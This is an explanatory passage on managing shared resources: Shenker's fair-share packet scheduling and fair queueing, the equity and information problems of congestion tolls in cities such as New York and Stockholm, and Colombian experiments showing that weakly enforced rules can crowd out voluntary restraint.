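A network can also change the game through the order in which it serves packets. In the model Scott Shenker analysed in 1995, packets arrive at random, and if senders together use a fraction X of the link, an average of X/(1 − X) packets are in the system. When the link serves packets in order of arrival, everyone's packets wait equally long, so a heavy sender delays others as much as itself. Under the rule Shenker called fair share, a light sender's packets wait only as long as they would if everyone sent at its rate, and heavier senders bear the remaining delay. The table shows two senders, the first using 20 percent of the link.

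| Second sender's use | Rule | First sender's packets in the system | Second sender's packets in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | In order of arrival | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | In order of arrival | 2 | 7 |
| 60% | Fair share | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| 70% | Fair share | 0.33 | 8.67 |

When the second sender speeds up under fair share, it alone pays for it.

Fair share would also solve the commons game for identical users. If each user could be made to bear the damage he would suffer if everyone took as much as he does, a user who takes x would earn x(1 − Nx). His best choice would be 1/(2N), which is the social optimum, and the rule would raise no revenue that had to be returned. Shenker proved that no such rule can guarantee the best result when users differ, but fair share guarantees a single equilibrium that senders reach quickly.

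Routers approximate this with fair queueing, which gives each connection its own queue and serves the queues in turn. It works only if the router can tell users apart, since a sender can claim a larger share by opening more connections. Fisheries have no equivalent, because no one can limit the fish available to a greedy skipper at sea the way a router holds back a greedy sender's packets.

### Who pays, and what the regulator has to know

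A flat charge is a greater burden on people with little money or no other way to travel. New York halves the daytime charge for low-income drivers after their first ten trips in a month. Cook and colleagues found that the gains in speed were spread broadly across rich and poor neighbourhoods, but the $9 charge is still a larger share of a smaller income. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports that the charge rearranged activity in the zone unevenly across income groups, without reducing it.

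A toll can also work better when drivers value their time differently. Suppose half of Pigou's drivers value a minute at $2 and the other half at $1, and the toll on the narrow road is 75 cents. Drivers in the first group take it, save half a minute worth $1, and gain 25 cents. The others stay on the wide road and are as well off as before the toll, and the city keeps the revenue. *Can Tolling Help Everyone* estimates that tolls on every lane of a motorway would raise welfare by $2,400 per road user a year but cost some users $2,390. Tolls on half the lanes would still bring a gain and leave no group of users worse off.

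That result depends on a free alternative that doesn't get slower, which many cities can't offer. Those cities have to answer the objection through how they use the revenue. A city could pay it out in equal shares, which would be worth most to the poor, or spend it on buses, which would help those poor people who use them. Voters seem to dislike charges less after seeing them work. Cook and colleagues report that support in Stockholm rose from 36 percent before the launch to 66 percent a year later.

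Setting an exact toll takes more information than any city has. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* points out that it would require each driver's route and emissions along with live traffic data, and that people often reject satellite tracking on privacy grounds. Cities therefore charge drivers when they cross the edge of a zone.

Inexact charges still achieve much of the gain if they are too low rather than too high. If the toll on Pigou's narrow road is half the right size, 750 drivers use the road and total travel time falls from 1,000 minutes to 812.5, three-quarters of the possible saving. If the toll is twice the right size, nobody uses the road and there is no saving. In the commons game with ten users, a tax of half the right size raises the surplus from 33 to 83 percent of the optimum. A city can also start with a low charge and adjust it in response to traffic. Singapore adjusts its charges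 to keep speeds within a target range.

Trial and error works less well for setting limits on a stock that regrows. Drivers lose some time each day until a city corrects a wrong toll, but a fishing cap that is too high leaves fewer fish the next year, when the same cap is even further above the right level.

### When an outside rule weakens restraint

The theory of tolls and quotas assumes that users are selfish. Where people already show some restraint, an outside rule may replace that restraint instead of adding to it, an effect economists call crowding out. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, cite a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when nobody offered them money for it.

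They tested the idea with the firewood game in Colombian villages, in which a group of eight did best if everyone gathered wood for 1 month a year, while selfish players would choose 6. After at least eight rounds without a rule, in which players averaged 4.3 months, five groups were given a limit of 1 month. Enforcement was weak, as it often is in such villages. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and inspected players were fined 100 points for each month over the limit. In theory, this would lead selfish players to gather for 5 months instead of 6 and raise their earnings by 73 percent.

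When a rule limited gathering and set fines for exceeding the limit, players at first cut their gathering to below 2 months. As they learned how rarely anyone was fined, they gathered more again, and in the last three rounds they averaged 4.1 months, about the same as before the rule. One group kept to the limit fairly well. The other four ended up gathering almost exactly as much as selfish players would, and earned 296 points a round, down from 373 just before the rule. The nine groups that were allowed to talk, instead of being given the rule, cut their gathering from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there.

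Five groups is a small sample, and one of them went the opposite way. All 14 groups went on to play with either a rule or talk, so there was no control group, and some of the later selfishness might have appeared anyway, although choices had been steady until then. The experiment does show that a weak rule can fail even where standard theory predicts it will help. It provides less evidence about strong rules. In Grenoble, where nobody could break the quotas, use fell by almost half and stayed near the target.

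Cardenas and colleagues doubt that stricter enforcement is always the answer, since inspectors cost money and the rule may bring smaller gains than the theory predicts. They suggest working with local organisations, so that breaking a rule means cheating one's neighbours and not only the government. This approach is not certain to work, as later Colombian trials that combined outside rules with talk had mixed results. The danger that outside rules will weaken voluntary restraint is also smaller on a city's roads or the Internet than in a village, because few people there hold back for the sake of strangers.
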